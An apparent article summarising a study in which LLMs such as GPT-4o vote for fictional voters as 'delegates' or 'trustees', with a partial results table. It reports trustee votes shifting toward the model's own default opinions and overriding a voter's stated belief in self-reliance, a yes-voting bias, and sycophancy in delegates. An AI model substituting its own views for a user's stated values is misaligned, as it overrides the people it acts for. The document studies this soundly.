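| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% | 87% | 91% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% | 80% | 73% |

The trustee came closer to expert opinion than the delegate did with three of the four models. On contested issues, it also came closer to each model's default, which is what the model supported when it had no information about a voter. Support for more immigration, for example, rose from 59% of votes to 92%. Votes cast on behalf of Republican profiles changed most, matching the default on contested issues 19% of the time with a delegate and nearly 62% with a trustee. Votes for low-income profiles also changed a lot, while those for Democratic profiles moved slightly away from the default.

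Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off between better-informed decisions and bias. However, a model acting as a trustee could produce both results just by moving toward its own default opinions, because those defaults almost always agreed with the experts. It would seem to show good judgment on vaccines and bias on immigration. To tell judgment from bias, researchers would need issues on which the evidence is clear and the model's default is wrong.

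Some trustee votes also contradicted each other. GPT-4o mini voted to raise tariffs on behalf of 97% of the profiles and to keep tariffs low on behalf of all of them, which looks like a bias toward voting yes. That bias doesn't explain GPT-4o's shift on immigration or housing, which appeared with both wordings.

The case for a delegate is that people are entitled to their own views, including views that cost them money. Another fictional Republican, Margaret, is in poor health and helps support her daughter and grandchildren. As her trustee, GPT-4o favored a government pension for everyone over 65 because she would benefit from the income. As her delegate, it voted no because she believes in self-reliance. The model didn't mention that belief in its explanation as trustee, so it treated her interests as mainly financial. If trustees became common, developers would also gain influence over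 many people's decisions at once.

A trustee can still serve someone better when the person lacks information or would regret their own choice. A delegate that only reproduces what its user thinks may also repeat the user's mistakes. Fulay and colleagues connect this with sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear.

A delegate may also fail to represent the individual. GPT-4o inferred Margaret's vote largely from her party and background, and a real person in her situation might well want the pension. The voters are fictional, so nobody could ask them whether the delegate had predicted their votes correctly or whether they would have accepted the trustee's reasons.

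A shopping agent doesn't have to play the same role in every decision. It could carry out a clear instruction as a delegate and still mention a drawback the user may have missed, such as the likely cost of a nonrefundable ticket. When the user leaves a decision open, the agent has to use some judgment, and its own defaults are then most likely to be mistaken for the user's interests. Fulay and colleagues think users should know when a system is acting as a trustee. For a purchase, users would also need to know which considerations the agent weighed, so that someone like Margaret could tell it to count self-reliance as well as money.
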